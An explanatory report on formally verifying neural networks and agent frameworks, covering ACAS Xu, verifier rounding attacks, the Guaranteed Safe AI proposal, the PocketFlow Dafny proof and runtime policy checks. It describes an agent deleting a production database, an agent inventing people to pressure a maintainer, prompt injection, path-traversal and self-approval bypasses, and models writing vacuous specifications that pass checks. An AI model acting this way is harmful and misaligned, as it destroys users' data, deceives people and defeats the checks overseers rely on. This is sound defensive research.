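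Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested because the specification was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. The networks are strongly biased toward their previous advice, which can give "clear of conflict" the worst score, and the researchers report that this was later judged acceptable. On a third property the program ran out of time, so the engineers learned nothing about the network.

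### Why the search has to split

A verifier of this kind searches for a violation, which for the head-on encounter is an input within the stated ranges that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The property holds if the verifier can prove that no such input exists. The hidden units make this proof hard. Each one computes a weighted sum and then applies a function called a ReLU, written $\max(0, z)$, which replaces a negative result with zero. A ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, but the network's output bends wherever one of its units switches from one side to the other.

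Two units are enough to show the difficulty. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$y = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier tries to prove this with interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so each term lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too weak, because the calculation does not account for the two terms never being large at once.

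Splitting the problem into cases solves it:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1, so $y \le 1$.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so $y \le 1$.

The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

In this example, a single comparison determined whether each of the two units was on or off. In general, each unit can be on or off separately, so $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than any computer could check. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete by showing that a network can encode any instance of a famous logic puzzle. Every known method can take exponentially long on some networks.

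Most networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex treats a unit's values before and after the ReLU as two separate numbers, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and corrects them as it searches. It splits a unit into cases only after correcting it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the rest. The head-on property took about 1,240 splits per network.

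Tools have since become much faster. Reluplex took more than four and a half days to check one of the ten properties on 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, including those for the property Reluplex had not finished, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property holds in 139 of the combinations and fails in 47.

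### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

These proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round the numbers they calculate with. Katz and colleagues measured the rounding error that accumulated in their own program, and acknowledged that measuring it did not guarantee a correct result.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned the gap into an attack. They trained small image classifiers and used a verifier called MIPVerify to certify images, meaning that no change to the pixels up to a set size could alter the classification. They then searched for exceptions in three steps:

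1. They dimmed a certified image until the verifier could only just certify it.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the classification.
3. They nudged that image's pixels at random, by up to two ten-millionths, until rounding tipped the classification over.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network, or 320 cases, and found the certified claim to be false in 82. One fast routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those. The network's weights were the same in every case, so whether the claim was true depended on the routine that did the arithmetic. The trusted base of such a proof therefore has to include the software and hardware that run the network.

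More careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough, because the deployed network may add its numbers in a different order or at a different precision. They built networks that detect such differences and change their output in response, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

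Someone has to construct these failures on purpose, since an aircraft is unlikely to meet by accident an input a ten-millionth from the edge of a certified region. But a company that accepts a network from an untrusted supplier, or lets strangers choose the inputs, has to allow for deliberate attacks. Demanding a slightly wider margin is not enough, because a supplier can scale a network's scores so that tiny errors become large ones. Jia and Rinard consider it sounder to use networks with only coarse, fixed steps, where the software can round every error away, though there has been much less research on how to train and verify such networks.

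Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The 2026 competition included problems with known answers and problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winning tool received one penalty for an incorrect result, and the tool in fourth place received 94. In earlier years the rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both count as correct. The organisers removed most of that tolerance in 2026.

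A tool can also give a correct answer without proving it. The entrant SobolBox samples many inputs and searches near the extremes, and if it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds. It did so correctly for 115 ACAS Xu problems without a penalty, but its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", and it received two penalties on another benchmark. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that other software can check. This would also make it less important who wrote the verifier. Anthropic's Claude Code, directed by two researchers, wrote Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second with no penalties.

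### What size of network the tools can handle

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025. It grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The best tool proved all of the network's 18 properties, which concerned slight changes to the image, from one pixel to all 150,528 values.

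The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because difficulty also depends on the network's design and on how much the input may vary. The 2026 benchmarks include two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. They have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. Each property allowed every colour value to change by one step out of 255. With 100 seconds for each property, the winning tool proved 123 of the 200.

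Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That may be a real advance, but this benchmark cannot confirm it, because the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all the problems with a counterexample. A faulty tool that always answered "holds" would also score 100%. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method tests whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. At one size of change, it certified 40% of 50 samples. It doubles its estimate of the error because a multiplier of 1.5 certified 54% but produced some false certificates in the tests, while doubling produced none. The choice of multiplier is therefore based on test results, and by the formula for clean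 runs, 50 clean samples are compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. Even a strict proof would rarely apply when a user changes a word, since that normally changes the numbers much more.

### From five numbers to customer data

Even a much faster verifier would not be enough for an agent, because someone must first specify the property to prove. The ACAS Xu property fits on two lines because each input is a physical measurement and each output is a piece of advice. A property such as "does not destroy customer data" cannot be written as a similar condition on inputs and outputs.

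The PocketOS agent's output was a short text containing `volumeDelete` and an identifier. That text would destroy customer data only if the volume held such data and no copy existed elsewhere. This information was in Railway's systems, but not in the model's output or, apparently, in anything the model had read. The same request would have been harmless if the identifier had belonged to an empty volume.

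A developer could choose a property that does concern the model's output, for example that it never writes the word `volumeDelete`. This is false of any useful model, since a user can ask it to repeat the word. The developer would have to limit the claim to some range of inputs, and there is no obvious way to do that. For ACAS Xu, the range can be defined by a minimum and a maximum for each of five measurements. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{4701}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and no simple set of bounds separates the emails an office might receive from the rest. Even if the property were proved, the agent could delete the volume with a script that never contains the word.

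Some researchers have verified small classifiers of sentences, which avoids part of this problem. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, the task is to recognise questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?" Software converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found that the network did so in 418. Even in those cases, a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

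### World model, specification and verifier

A proof about customer data requires a description of the data and of how the agent's actions affect it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general proposal around this requirement, with three components. The world model is "a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world". The safety specification is "a mathematical description of what effects are acceptable". The verifier provides an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

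For the office's shared drive, the world model would list the files, their copies, and how each available command changes them. The specification could be that every accounts file stays recoverable. This would also prohibit destroying a file by overwriting it, which a rule against deleting certain paths would not. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of the agent's actions could leave an accounts file with no remaining copy.

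The definition uses "guaranteed" broadly, since the certificate may be a proof for all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact with enough computation. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. They also require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

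The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal's case against relying on tests resembles the arguments about rare failures. It notes that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. It also discusses a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. One may conclude that the car's failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles, but by the formula for clean runs, the confidence in that conclusion is only 63%. The confidence falls further if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

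The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal compares the present state of AI to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proofs, because engineers made bridges safer with calculations and generous safety margins, without proving that a bridge could not fall.

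ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. Small systems with all three components already exist, and the 2026 competition includes several:

| System | What represents the world | Property | Result of the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | A small network trained to imitate a drone's motion in two dimensions | A measure of the distance from the target state keeps falling | 68 proved, 12 violated |
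| Aircraft steering on a taxiway | A network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and two numbers for the surroundings | The steering stays close to a simple formula | 59 proved, 1 violated |
| Forecasts for a power grid | The equations for alternating current | Limits on lines, generators and voltages hold within a tolerance when demand shifts | 62 proved, 6 violated, 1 unsettled |

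Each proof is only as reliable as the model in the middle column. The drone result concerns a network that imitates a drone, and the proof does not limit how far a real drone may depart from the imitation. On the taxiway, two numbers represent everything that can change in the surroundings, so the proof does not cover an object on the tarmac that those numbers cannot describe. The grid is the most favourable case because physicists know the equations, but even there, the benchmark's designers say that the way they vary demand does not exactly match physical laws.

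### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. They point out that even the most careful engineering today has no proofs covering how a system will behave in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, but this covered programming errors and not a defective transistor or the physics of the landing. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Self-driving cars also come with no proof that they will not crash, despite heavy investment.

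Proving that an unfamiliar DNA sequence is harmless is harder still, because a verifier would need a model of its effects on the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need to know the body's starting state, and Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

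Defenders reply that the proposal does not need a simulated body. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. A verifier can check this because it is a question about strings of letters, much like a question about file paths. Defenders also give other restricted examples, such as robots that install solar panels and speak to people only from a structured script. The reply is sound for those uses, but it gives up much of the original aim. The list will not contain a pathogen that somebody designs next year, and a general-purpose agent is useful largely because nobody has restricted its tasks in advance.

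The PocketOS deletion is a more ordinary test case for the proposal. An accurate world model would have included the fact that the token could delete volumes, which Crane did not know. If he had written the model from what he believed, a verifier could have produced a valid proof that the data was safe, and the agent could still have deleted it.

Another reply is that the guarantee can be a probability. This is more realistic than a promise of zero risk, but the chance that the model itself is wrong has to go into the calculation:

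$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model correct}) + P(\text{model wrong})$$

Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in a billion, and the second term, the chance that the model omits something important, is 1%. The limit on the total is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. Only evidence about the world can reduce the second term, and the usual difficulties with testing apply to that evidence. The proof is still useful because engineers can stop testing for failures that it excludes and use the time to check its assumptions.

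Some of that checking can continue while the system is in use. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that an internal model an AI system learns for itself can predict well and still be inadequate for safety assurance. The model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how worse visibility or a degraded sensor would affect safety, which is a question about causes. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car validated under certain conditions. The car must keep checking whether those conditions still hold and, if they don't, determine what that means for safety. It could then slow down or stop.

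Monitoring of this kind works well for visibility, which a sensor can measure before anything goes wrong. It would have helped PocketOS much less, because the false assumption was about what a token could do, and the deletion took nine seconds. Someone would have had to know that the token's permissions were worth monitoring, and anyone who knew that could have replaced the token instead.

Critics also doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles in time. AI can already write a competitive verifier, as Vibecheck shows, but the verifier was already the most developed component. Faster progress on it doesn't settle how anyone would discover that the world model lacks a fact such as the token's permissions.

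### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more sweeping objection, based on Rice's theorem, is that such guarantees are mathematically impossible. The theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, is that no procedure can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete the accounts file. Take any program $P$ that never deletes the file, and write a new program that runs $P$ and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file exactly when $P$ finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such $P$ will eventually finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

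The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. A program that contains no instruction for changing files is easy to prove safe, however complicated the rest of it is. An ACAS Xu network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons and then stops, so a verifier can in principle settle any property like the ten above, even if some take too long in practice. A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe, though it will then reject some safe ones.

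Engineers can therefore choose a system that is easy to prove things about. An agent's model is a poor candidate, but the framework around it is ordinary software. Engineers can keep the framework small and give it a single delete function that accepts only paths in the temporary folder. Moon and Varshney took this approach when they proved properties of the PocketFlow framework.

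## Proof about the software around the model: the PocketFlow verification

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. According to the project's page, Pocket Flow, a developer lays out a program as a graph in which each node does a small task and labelled connections determine which node runs next. Larger frameworks such as LangGraph have a similar loop at their centre, so PocketFlow was a sensible first framework to verify. In May 2026, Moon and Varshney published a proof that a version of PocketFlow performs only permitted actions, whatever the model outputs.

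The proof does not cover the ordinary PocketFlow package. Moon and Varshney had language models describe the framework's behaviour in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write conditions beside the code, and the verifier tries to prove that they hold in every possible run. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python, and a developer has to run that translation to benefit from the proof.

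### The model as a method with no body

In the Dafny code, a method called `GetActionFromLLM` represents the model. It has a return type, `Action`, but no body that would limit what it can return, so the verifier has to allow for every value of that type. Verification engineers call this technique "havoc".

The technique works because later code can restrict a value regardless of where it came from. Suppose a thermostat program receives a number from an unknown source and replaces anything above 25 with 25 before it sets the heating. Without any information about the source, a verifier can prove that the program never sets the heating above 25 degrees. Moon and Varshney treat the model as such a source, so their proof doesn't depend on the model's training, its instructions or anything an attacker has put in its inbox.

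The proof still holds when the model samples its tokens at random, because every run produces some sequence of actions and the proof covers all sequences. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which extends a typed programming language with calls to an agent, also treats the model as an arbitrary function, but leaves randomness out of the mathematics.

"Every value" means every value of PocketFlow's `Action` type, which has four kinds of action, with arguments such as a file path. A parser has to turn the model's text into an `Action` before the proved code receives it.

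### States, events and the safety predicate

Moon and Varshney describe each step of the framework with four things:

- The state $s$ is what the framework has recorded so far, including the paths it has read, the tools it has called and the number of steps it has taken.
- The action $a$ is the model's request.
- The boundary event $e$ is what the framework does in response, such as opening a file. If the framework refuses, the event is one that has no effect.
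- The new state $s'$ is the record after the step.

The safety predicate $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ is a formula that is true of acceptable steps and false of all others. For PocketFlow it combines three rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{StartsWith}(\text{path},\ \text{workspace root}) && \text{for every file read}\\
&\text{tool} \in \text{approved tools} && \text{for every tool call}\\
&\text{steps} \le \text{maximum} && \text{at all times}
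\end{aligned}$$

The predicate includes the event, so a framework that reads a forbidden file violates it even if the framework leaves the file out of its records. The state could also hold more of the task's history, which would let rules depend on the agent's earlier actions, but these three rules need very little of that history.

### The theorem and its induction

The soundness theorem concerns two descriptions of the framework. The abstract machine is a short specification of what may happen at the boundary. The operational machine describes what the framework's code does, in more detail. The theorem has two premises:

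1. Every step of the abstract machine is safe, for every sequence of actions.
2. The operational machine refines the abstract one. The two start in matching states. From then on, whenever the operational machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take one with the same action and a matching event, and end in a matching state. If the abstract step is safe, so is the operational one.

The conclusion is that the operational machine never takes an unsafe step:

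$$\text{for all } a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots \text{ and every } i \ge 0:\quad \Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

The proof is by induction over the steps. The operational and abstract machines match at the start. When the model requests an action, which may be anything the type allows, the operational machine responds, and refinement guarantees that the abstract machine has a matching step. The abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions, so this step is safe, and therefore the operational step is too. The machines still match afterwards, so the same reasoning applies to every later request.

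This argument is short and would work for almost any framework. Proving that its premises hold for particular code is harder, and Dafny checks that proof too. Using two machines helps because a person can read the shorter one and judge whether its rules are right.

### A forbidden read, step by step

Suppose the office's agent runs in this framework with `/shared/temp` as its workspace root, and an instruction planted in an email causes the model to request `/shared/accounts-2024.xlsx`.

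1. The parser turns the model's text into an `Action`, a file read with that path.
2. The framework's loop receives the action. In the proof, this is the arbitrary value that the method with no body returned.
3. The loop compares the path with the workspace root. The path does not start with `/shared/temp`.
4. The loop emits an event with no effect. It opens no file, and the list of paths it has read stays the same.
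5. The abstract machine takes a matching step, also with no effect. The step satisfies the safety predicate because no read has taken place.

The model can try again with a different justification, but the loop never examines the justification. The maximum number of steps also limits how many times the model can try.

But the rule compares text, so the path `/shared/temp/../accounts-2024.xlsx` would pass because it starts with `/shared/temp`. An operating system treats `..` as an instruction to go up one folder, so it would open the accounts file. A path in a neighbouring folder called `/shared/temp-old` would also pass. Unless other code works out the file's real location first, the framework permits both reads and the proof remains valid. A better rule would compare real locations, but finding them can require information from the file system, which the published rules do not describe.

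The three rules also don't cover deletion. A delete function would be a tool, and the rule for tools only determines whether the agent may call it. To protect the accounts file, the office would need another rule limiting which paths the agent may pass to that tool, and a proof that the framework enforces that rule.

### Two programs and four runs

Moon and Varshney automated most of the work with a seven-phase workflow, also built on PocketFlow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran the workflow four times in total on two example programs, a file-reading agent and an agent that looks up documents before it answers a question. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

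Dafny proved everything required in all four runs, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path from one node of the program to another. This is fast because Dafny doesn't have to analyse the neural network. Proofs about the small ACAS Xu networks took hours, whereas the PocketFlow proof covers only four kinds of action, however large the model is. An interface with dozens of kinds would need more cases, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried one.

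Nobody has to trust the language models to write correct proofs, because Dafny rejects incorrect ones. But Dafny can't check whether a specification matches what the owner wants, and language models wrote much of the specification too. Moon and Varshney took two precautions. In the first, which they call an information barrier, the model that writes the safety property receives a template and a description of the interface but not the code, so it cannot write a property that merely describes what the code already does. They also ran the pipeline without the barrier for comparison.

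The other precaution is a set of three checks that every specification must pass. First, the tool must confirm within 30 seconds that the Dafny text is well formed. Second, the pipeline removes most of the proof's content, and verification must then fail, because a specification that still passed would require almost nothing. Third, a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and verification must fail again.

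### The list that stayed empty

Every specification passed all three gates, including some with a rule that restricted nothing. The document agent records what it reads in a list called `docs_read` and may read only documents in `allowed_docs`. The template had neither list, and its nearest equivalents were `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

Without the barrier, the model saw that nothing in the template corresponded to documents, and it left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The rule was that every entry in `tool_calls` must be an approved tool:

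$$\text{for every } t \in \texttt{tool\_calls}:\quad t \in \texttt{allowed\_tools}$$

The list was always empty, so the rule was vacuously true whatever the agent read. In the same way, "every payment in the log was approved" is true of an empty log, even if money has been paid out.

With the barrier, the model used `tool_calls` to represent the documents. The names were misleading, but the rule did restrict what the agent could read. The barrier helped here, but one program is little evidence that it usually helps. The gates missed the empty list because they tested other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney call the gates necessary but not sufficient, and propose adding a check that at least one possible run puts an entry in each list.

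Other researchers have found many proofs that establish less than a reader would assume. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for writing programs with Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no condition on the program's result, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification.

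For most of the programs, Dafny had not proved that the answers were right, although someone who read "99.1% verified" would probably think it had. This does not mean that 98% of the programs were wrong. A programmer can write a useful condition without referring to a separate definition, and the original method relied on examples that Dafny checks only when the program runs.

Requiring a reference to the specification doesn't solve the problem either, because the specification may be too weak. If a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that always returns 0 will pass. In the researchers' own system, every verified program had such a reference, yet 11.5% of them failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks models to fix real software with machine-checked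 proofs, reports that an audit rejected a third to a half of the specifications that models wrote themselves, and close to two thirds when the models did the whole task.

People make the same mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes bugs, some of them years old, in the specifications of code that engineers had already verified. A search for conditions that the verifier never reached exposed some of these bugs, and its purpose is similar to that of the gate that strips out the proof. *VerusEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating specifications that language models write, also checks for vacuous ones and does not need a correct specification for comparison.

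### What still has to be right

Moon and Varshney list what a user of the verified framework still has to trust:

- the policy, meaning the three rules
- the definitions of which abstract states and events match which operational ones
- the assumption that every outside effect goes through the proved loop
- the parser and a small piece of connecting code, which pass the model's requests to the loop
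- Dafny's verifier and its compiler, which produces the Python

The proof also does not cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware. The list does not include the model, its prompts or its training. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, similarly relies on the translation to Python, the transport of messages and the behaviour of external tools being correct.

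According to Moon and Varshney, a deployed system can fail in three ways:

| What goes wrong | Example on the shared drive | Does Dafny report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The refinement proof fails | A programmer changes the loop so that it opens a file before checking the path | Yes |
| An effect bypasses the boundary | The Python code of an approved tool opens the accounts file by itself | No |
| The policy omits something | A path containing `..` passes the text comparison | No |

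A failed proof is the least worrying of these three cases because developers learn about it before release, whereas Dafny reports success in the other two.

Complete mediation requires that no effect can bypass the boundary. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it a principle of computer security in 1975, and *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." PocketFlow makes this harder to ensure in one respect, because it has no built-in tools. Developers write their own, and a tool's code can do anything that Python and the operating system allow. The proof covers the decision to call the tool but not what the tool does.

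Experience with other verified software suggests that faults are likely to be in these trusted parts. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three systems whose developers had proved them correct, including IronFleet, whose style of proof Moon and Varshney follow. Of the 16 bugs the study found, 11 were in the code connecting the proved part to the outside world, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. None were in the proved protocols. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports the same pattern for a compiler, with problems in the specification and the unverified parts but none in the verified parts.

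One of the 16 bugs, in a storage system called Verdi, is particularly relevant to agents. A client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second command. The connecting code split the text at the line break, and the server executed the second command too. An agent's parser also turns text into commands, and an attacker who can plant instructions may influence that text. Moon and Varshney tested their compiled framework with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. Those tests started with actions that already had the right type, so they are little help in finding faults in the parser.

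### A shell as one permitted action

If one of the approved tools is a command shell, the agent can do almost anything without breaking any of the three rules. The model would request `run_shell` with a command as its argument, and the framework would find `run_shell` on the approved list and pass the command to the operating system. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single `curl` request. An agent could make the same request through `run_shell` without bypassing the boundary, and the proof would still be correct.

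How much the proof excludes therefore depends on how much the model can express in one action:

| Approved tool | What the model chooses | What a proof could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_temp_file(number)` | An entry on a fixed menu of temporary files | Every request to delete another file |
| `delete_file(path)` | Any path | Requests for paths that the policy forbids |
| `run_shell(command)` | Any command | Almost nothing |

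Moon and Varshney write that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the guarantee is only as strong as whatever restricts the shell. They recommend narrow interfaces and a sandbox, which confines the whole process at a lower level. Narrow interfaces are practical for an agent that tidies temporary files, but much less so for a coding agent, which people use largely because it can run whatever commands a task needs.

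The proof also does not cover properties of content such as whether free text is true, because the framework cannot calculate them. If the agent has a tool that sends a report to the office manager, a rule can restrict the recipient and the length of the report, because the framework can calculate both. A developer could also have the framework fill in some facts from its own records, such as the number of deleted files, but the model could still falsely write that the files were unimportant.

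Deception and manipulation raise the same difficulty. When the Mythos 5 agent invented people to put pressure on a maintainer, it did so by sending messages. A framework that permitted messages to that project would have allowed each one. A rule against all messages to strangers would have blocked them, but it would also have blocked honest messages.

### The comparison with seL4

Treating the untrusted part of a system as arbitrary is older than language models. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the same kind of step-by-step matching in *seL4* to verify the seL4 kernel, the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. They modelled user programs as making arbitrary changes to any memory those programs can access. The proof therefore covers all user behaviour, whether "benign, buggy, or malicious", including that of an agent running as a user program.

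The seL4 proof was much larger, covering 8,700 lines of C and taking about 20 person-years, including developing the tools. It also establishes more than three rules, because it shows that the C code behaves exactly as a full specification of the kernel describes.

seL4's proof also rests on written assumptions, as the PocketFlow proof does, but about a much smaller layer. The current list covers the hardware, the startup code, about 340 lines of assembly code, and devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. A cosmic ray that changes a number in memory could also make the kernel behave in ways the proof rules out. PocketFlow's Python runs on top of all this and usually on Linux, which has no comparable proof. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw that let ordinary users gain full control of Linux machines and existed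 for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

The seL4 project's own record is good evidence for the value of proof and for taking its assumptions seriously. The project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over that time, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code. The project has an interest in reporting this, but Fonseca and colleagues found much the same in systems that other people had built.

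Such proofs also take much less effort than they used to. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days with Claude Code writing most of the proofs. The 102 days are calendar time, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figure, which measures labour. The xv6 proof also does not cover leaks of information between programs, but it includes the assembly and startup code and works from the compiled program on a detailed model of the processor. During the work, the researchers found a bug in that model, which others had written and adopted as a standard. An assumption about hardware can therefore be wrong because of an error in the model as well as a fault in the machine.

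Their theorem also addresses the problem of the shell. Users of xv6 can run an unverified program in a sandbox. From that point until the machine restarts, the theorem allows any output on the screen, because the program may print anything. It still guarantees that the kernel stays intact and that the program changes only the files it was explicitly given. A proof about a lower layer can therefore guarantee some protection even when the layer above blocks nothing. This protection would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was on another company's computers.

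Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that a computer that never printed anything would satisfy their theorem, which specifies only what output is allowed. They ran the system and saw that it did print. The PocketFlow theorem has the same limitation, because a framework that refused every request would satisfy all three rules.

### Better models and the same proof

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as "invariant to model capability over the modeled typed action boundary". This is correct for the theorem, because the proof covers every sequence of actions, including any better ones a more capable model may choose. The strongest reason to put effort into the framework is that a developer who switches to a new model doesn't need a new proof. By contrast, a clean test record has to be built again for the new model, and an inability argument may fail altogether.

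The assumptions are a different matter. Moon and Varshney accept that a model could defeat the system through a gap in the specification or a difference between the specification and the running code. They argue that such gaps do not grow as models improve. That is true, but a better model, such as OpenAI's Astra, is more likely to find them:

$$P(\text{forbidden effect}) = P(\text{gap exists}) \times P(\text{agent uses it} \mid \text{gap exists})$$

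Suppose there is a 5% chance that the policy or the parser has a usable gap. If the agent would use such a gap one time in 1,000, the probability of a prohibited action is 0.005%. If a later model would nearly always use it, the probability rises to close to 5%, even though the framework is unchanged.

Moon and Varshney compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity if the operators lose control. The comparison is fair for the proved part but less fair for the rest, because an agent, unlike a reactor, sometimes looks for a way around a restriction when it is stuck on a task.

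Unlike a fix to the model itself, a fix to the text comparison for paths stays in place for every later model. Better AI also helps developers find the gaps first. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, for example, found 11 bugs in xv6 while verifying it with agents. A bigger risk may be that people give better models more to do. An office that starts with a menu of temporary files may add a general delete function a few months later, and then a shell. The proof would still hold after each change, but it would rule out less each time.

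## Checking each action against written policy: Soteria, Agenra and commercial tools

An office can give its agent a general delete function and still block particular deletions if software checks each request against a written policy before carrying it out. PocketFlow's three rules were a very small policy, and checking them required little information beyond the request itself. Checking a rule such as "no deletion without approval" also requires the company's records and a history of events so far.

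### A rule for the PocketOS database

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, describe a simple form of run-time check, a function with two possible results:

$$g(\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The function reads the company's data but changes nothing, and it does not call a language model. A rejected request never reaches the tool.

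A policy for PocketOS could say that nobody may delete a production volume without a recorded approval. Written as a condition on everything that has happened so far, with $\prec$ meaning "came before", it becomes:

$$\forall d \in \text{deletions}:\ \text{production}(d.\text{volume}) \Rightarrow \exists a \in \text{approvals}:\ a \prec d \,\wedge\, a.\text{volume} = d.\text{volume}$$

The check would have handled the agent's request in four steps:

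1. It reads the operation, `volumeDelete`, and the volume's identifier from the request.
2. It looks up the identifier and finds that the volume belongs to production.
3. It searches the approvals for one that names this volume.
4. It finds none and rejects the request.

The agent's belief that the volume belonged to staging would not have affected the check if the label came from the company's or the cloud provider's records. Someone must have labelled the volume correctly, and the agent must be unable to change the label. Tool descriptions must meet the same conditions. In a test of the authorisation language *Agenra*, researchers declared fewer effects for a tool than it had, and the monitor allowed a deletion that the declaration left out.

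The approval also has to come from a person. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran recorded agent sessions through a policy checker. In one attack, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted something. The checker counted the agent's own call as an approval and raised no alarm.

Every action must also pass through the check, a requirement called complete mediation. A check attached to a tool called `delete_volume` would not have applied to the agent's `curl` request. PocketOS could have kept its Railway token inside the checking software, where the agent could not read it.

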